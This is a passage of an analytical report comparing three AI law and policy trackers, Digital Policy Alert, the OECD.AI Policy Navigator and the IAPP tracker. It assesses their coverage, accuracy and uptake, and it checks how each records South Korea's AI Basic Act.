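The state figure may also be too low. Stanford's AI Index counted 150 state laws in 2025 alone, while the tracker lists 244 state developments, including proposals, over almost seven years. Stanford may define an AI law more broadly, but the tracker's coverage of the states is probably selective too.

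Growth over time is just as hard to interpret. In mid-2024, Digital Policy Alert reported over 600 developments in AI regulation and enforcement. The total has since nearly tripled, partly because the team widened its coverage.

The November report includes a closer reading of 84 laws from 19 jurisdictions. This is a better basis for comparing what governments require, because someone has read the texts, and it is far larger than the team's 2024 study of eleven rulebooks. But a set of laws leaves out investigations and court orders, and this one covers fewer than a third of the tracker's jurisdictions. It averages between four and five laws per jurisdiction, so the choice of laws matters a great deal. The 84 laws can show how rules differ, while the 1,756 developments show where the team has seen activity, so a finding from one set doesn't automatically hold for the other.

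### Gaps, errors and safeguards

The tracker covers over 60 jurisdictions, so most of the world's countries are missing. If a search for a country returns nothing, the country may have no digital rules, or the team may not track it. The Activity Tracker page makes it harder to tell which, since it mentions only the G20, EU member states and Switzerland. International declarations bring in some other governments but reveal little about their domestic laws. The main safeguard against misreading an empty result is the handbook, where Fritz and Giardini note additions to the coverage.

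The team also follows some of the covered countries more closely than others. Its roundup for September 2026 mentions daily monitoring of the G20 countries but not of the African and Southeast Asian countries added later, so new rules from those places may take longer to appear.

The records begin fifteen months before the tracker's launch, so its staff had to reconstruct that period afterwards and may have missed bills that failed quickly and left little trace. In February 2025 the team added "government access to data" as a policy instrument, and a chart of that instrument would show a misleading jump unless staff relabelled the older records. A researcher can reduce these problems by studying only countries and categories that the team has followed throughout the period.

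The Digital Policy Alert relies on official sources, which protects users from rumours and mistaken news reports, and it links to those sources so that users can check a disputed summary. But it misses documents that its team never found or that governments never published. It also misses private pressure on companies and unwritten enforcement priorities, which can affect a market as much as a new guideline does. Language is another obstacle, although the Digital Policy Alert chatbot answers in the user's own language.

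Finally, staff decide what counts as a digital policy and which labels to give it. The two-step check before publication should catch many mistakes, and the published classification lets users see what the labels mean. Some choices are still hard to guess. For instance, the team files the creation of new AI agencies under "design and testing standards", where someone looking for institutional reforms might not search.

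The descriptions of these safeguards all come from the team itself, which cites no outside audit of the database's accuracy or completeness. Ferracane and colleagues critiqued the tracker but did not check a sample of its records against official sources, and Stanford's hand check covered a separate dataset. A proper test would identify relevant acts in several countries' official gazettes and count how many the tracker had recorded. Independent analysts could then classify the same acts to see how often they agreed with the staff.

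### How the three trackers differ

The OECD's counterpart is the Policy Navigator, a section of OECD.AI. The OECD (2026) describes it as a "living repository" with entries from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Each entry is a policy initiative, which can be a law, a national strategy or a spending programme. OECD.AI also has a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI and a toolkit that helps governments plan policies.

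Each Navigator entry shows who added it, who last updated it, and when. For South Korea's main AI law, both are listed as "OECD analyst". Governments probably submit some entries themselves, since a contributor field would be of little use if analysts wrote them all. The South Korean entry doesn't name a second reviewer or show whether a government official confirmed it. The dates help a reader judge how current the information is, but they don't prove that anyone checked it.

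The IAPP's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* is closer to a reference guide than a database. The January 2026 edition covers 29 jurisdictions, with four columns for each: specific AI laws or policies, the relevant authorities, other relevant laws, and the wider context. The IAPP acknowledges that the tracker covers only some jurisdictions and leaves out some initiatives within them.

Its contributors include IAPP researchers, a former intern and a lawyer at an outside firm. Readers can also send in corrections. The contributors draw on sources including official documents, law firm articles, news reports and, for one Peruvian agency, Wikipedia. In the South Korean entry, a link to a Reuters story has a tag from ChatGPT, which suggests that a contributor found the story with the chatbot.

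The tracker's web page, *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* (Jones, 2023), gives 6 October 2026 as the date of the latest update. The IAPP marks the tracker as member content, and non-members can read the introduction and a partial list of contributors before an invitation to join. They can still read the older January 2026 edition, which opens as a PDF without a login.

| | Digital Policy Alert | OECD.AI Policy Navigator | IAPP tracker |
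|---|---|---|---|
| **Who supplies entries** | Its own staff, with software | OECD analysts, probably with government submissions | IAPP researchers and outside contributors, with readers' suggestions |
| **Scope** | The digital economy, including AI | AI strategies, programmes and regulation | AI laws and policies, with related laws |
| **Coverage** | Over 60 jurisdictions | Over 80 jurisdictions and organisations | 29 jurisdictions in January 2026 |
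| **Unit recorded** | Policy change, divided into dated events | Policy initiative | Jurisdiction |
| **Enforcement** | Investigations, orders, fines and court rulings | None in the South Korean entry; incidents have a separate monitor | Names of authorities and occasional cases |
| **Updating** | Daily monitoring of the G20 | Entry by entry, with dates shown | Periodic editions, most recently in October 2026 |
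| **Download or browsing** | Excel, CSV or the full dataset | Online browsing with filters | PDF of the January edition |
| **Cost** | Core service free | Free to read online | Membership for the current edition |

The coverage figures are not directly comparable, because an OECD entry for a country might be a single strategy document, while the Digital Policy Alert may hold hundreds of records for the same country. The OECD's figure also includes organisations, so the number of countries may be lower than 80.

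### One South Korean law in all three

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. The law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* confirms that date and lists promulgation on 21 January 2025 and entry into force on 22 January 2026. Looking up the Act in each tracker is a small test of accuracy and usefulness.

The Digital Policy Alert has at least three policy changes for this one law:

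- Digital Policy Alert's *User rights in Bill on Development of Artificial Intelligence* is under consumer protection.
- Digital Policy Alert's *Design requirements in Bill on Development of Artificial Intelligence* is under design and testing standards.
- Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust-Based Foundations* covers the new public bodies, also under design and testing standards.

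The last three of the four dates in the timeline for user rights match DLA Piper's, but the first is more doubtful. Digital Policy Alert says the National Assembly's science and technology committee approved the bill on 17 December 2024. According to the OECD, that committee approved it on 26 November, and the legislation and judiciary committee did so on 17 December. At least one of the two sources is wrong. The error would hardly matter to a company preparing to comply, but it would affect a study of how quickly bills move through parliament.

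Digital Policy Alert is less helpful on what the Act requires. Its account of the design requirements defines "high-impact" AI as systems that may endanger life, safety or fundamental rights in fields such as energy, food production and medical devices. Most of the rest covers what the government may do, such as setting ethical principles and promoting voluntary certification, so a company would have to read the law itself to find its duties.

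The database is stronger on what followed the Act. The team's roundup for January 2026 links the Act to its enforcement decree, a set of ministry guidelines and a new bill on AI data centres. The decree helps define the law's reach. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that a presidential decree may add other areas to the law's list of high-impact uses. The OECD's entry does not mention the decree.

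That entry introduces the Act's purpose better. It traces the debate to a first proposal in July 2020 and explains how legislators combined 19 bills. It also describes the law's three aims: creating national institutions, supporting the AI industry, and regulating high-risk and generative AI. This shows that the Act is an industrial policy as well as a safety law, which is hard to see from separate records on user rights and design requirements.

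But the OECD added the entry only on 1 July 2026, eighteen months after the Act passed and five months after it took effect. The entry also uses the name "National AI Committee", which the National Assembly had changed to "National AI Strategy Committee" in an amendment passed in December 2025. It calls South Korea the second country to enact such legislation but names two predecessors, one of which is an American executive order, not legislation.

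The OECD's classification creates a bigger problem for researchers. Its analysts put South Korea's Act under "other AI policy initiatives, programmes and projects", although the OECD has a category for regulation. The OECD's *Emerging AI-related regulation* defines that category to cover rules on new technologies in general, and gives the EU's data protection law and bioethics legislation as examples. Someone who counted AI laws by this category would miss the Act and might include laws about gene editing.

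The IAPP's summary is the most useful for a company lawyer. Its two short paragraphs list transparency duties, advance notice to users, labels on AI-generated content and special measures for high-risk systems. They also compare South Korea's Act with the EU's AI Act, noting that South Korea targets other types of system and applies the same obligations throughout the supply chain. The next columns list nine authorities and organisations and eight related laws, but the entry gives no dates for the Act's passage or entry into force. The IAPP also refers readers to a fuller analysis by Kyoungjin Choi, a South Korean law professor, but *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* is available only to members.

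Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*, a news report from the day before the Act took effect, describes a guidance period of at least one year before the government imposes fines. The authorities would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. This delay is missing from the OECD's and the IAPP's accounts and from the Digital Policy Alert's January roundup. A company that relied on any of these three sources could correctly identify its duties and still misjudge its immediate risk of a penalty.

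### Comparing uptake

OECD.AI is far ahead in citations by public institutions. The OECD's list of institutions that cite it has fifteen entries from governments and similar bodies, including the European Central Bank, the World Bank, the IMF and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The OECD compiled the list itself but names the citing documents, so the list is much easier to check than the Digital Policy Alert's general statement about regular users.

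Most of these citations have little to do with the Policy Navigator. Six concern the OECD's definitions, principles or recommendation on AI. Five describe joint projects, meetings or the OECD's own work. In a March 2026 speech, the European Central Bank's chief economist used the OECD's index of how countries apply its AI recommendation. The World Bank used OECD.AI data for a chart on AI publications and patents. None of the fifteen entries shows an outside institution relying on a particular policy record.

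The most consequential entry concerns the EU's AI Act. In December 2023 the Council of the EU announced that negotiators had aligned the Act's definition of an AI system with the OECD's approach. Nobody has documented a legislative decision that can be traced to the Digital Policy Alert in this way. But the OECD's influence came from a standard that governments had negotiated there, and a database of policies could not have had the same authority.

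*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an April 2026 discussion among officials and other specialists about how to map AI governance. The participants wanted to build on existing OECD resources, including the Navigator, instead of starting again. They also wanted maps to stay current, because the field can change within a week. The Navigator can fall far short of that, as the eighteen-month delay for South Korea's law shows.

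There is less evidence of use for the IAPP tracker. A page on one of the European Commission's online platforms, *IAPP Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, recommends it in words taken largely from the IAPP's introduction, which shows little beyond awareness of the tracker. Its natural audience is lawyers and compliance staff, and much of their use would happen inside companies.

The Digital Policy Alert has similar listings. TSPA's *Digital Policy Alert’s Activity Tracker* includes it in a collection of resources for people who handle harmful content and abuse on online platforms. EU DisinfoLab (2026), which studies disinformation, goes further and includes the tracker in a template for documenting incidents. In one step, EU DisinfoLab asks researchers whether an incident matches an existing European Commission case under the Digital Services Act and suggests that they check the Digital Policy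 Alert. This is a practical use for the tracker's enforcement records, although the template doesn't show how many researchers follow the suggestion.

The IAPP, which publishes a competing tracker, also uses the Digital Policy Alert. The tracker's January 2026 edition links to the Digital Policy Alert's records for an Argentine bill on personal data in AI systems and for South Korea's draft enforcement decree. For another Argentine bill, it links directly to a document from the country's Congress. The IAPP used the Digital Policy Alert as evidence for specific legal developments, which counts as data use on a small scale. With only two such links among hundreds, the IAPP doesn't depend on the database, but it trusted the records enough to send its own readers there.

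### Which tracker to use

The Digital Policy Alert is best for following a bill or an enforcement case through each step, especially in a G20 country. It is also the most practical for statistical work, because users can download the records with their dates and labels. A researcher counting laws should first remove pending proposals and combine records for the same statute.

OECD.AI is better for learning how a law fits into a government's wider AI strategy, or for finding programmes that never become legislation, but its entries need to be checked against a recent source. The IAPP tracker is the quickest starting point for a lawyer who needs to know which authorities and existing laws matter in an unfamiliar country, if it covers that country. For a decision about compliance, the lawyer still has to read the official text and the regulator's latest guidance, which all three resources can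 help find.
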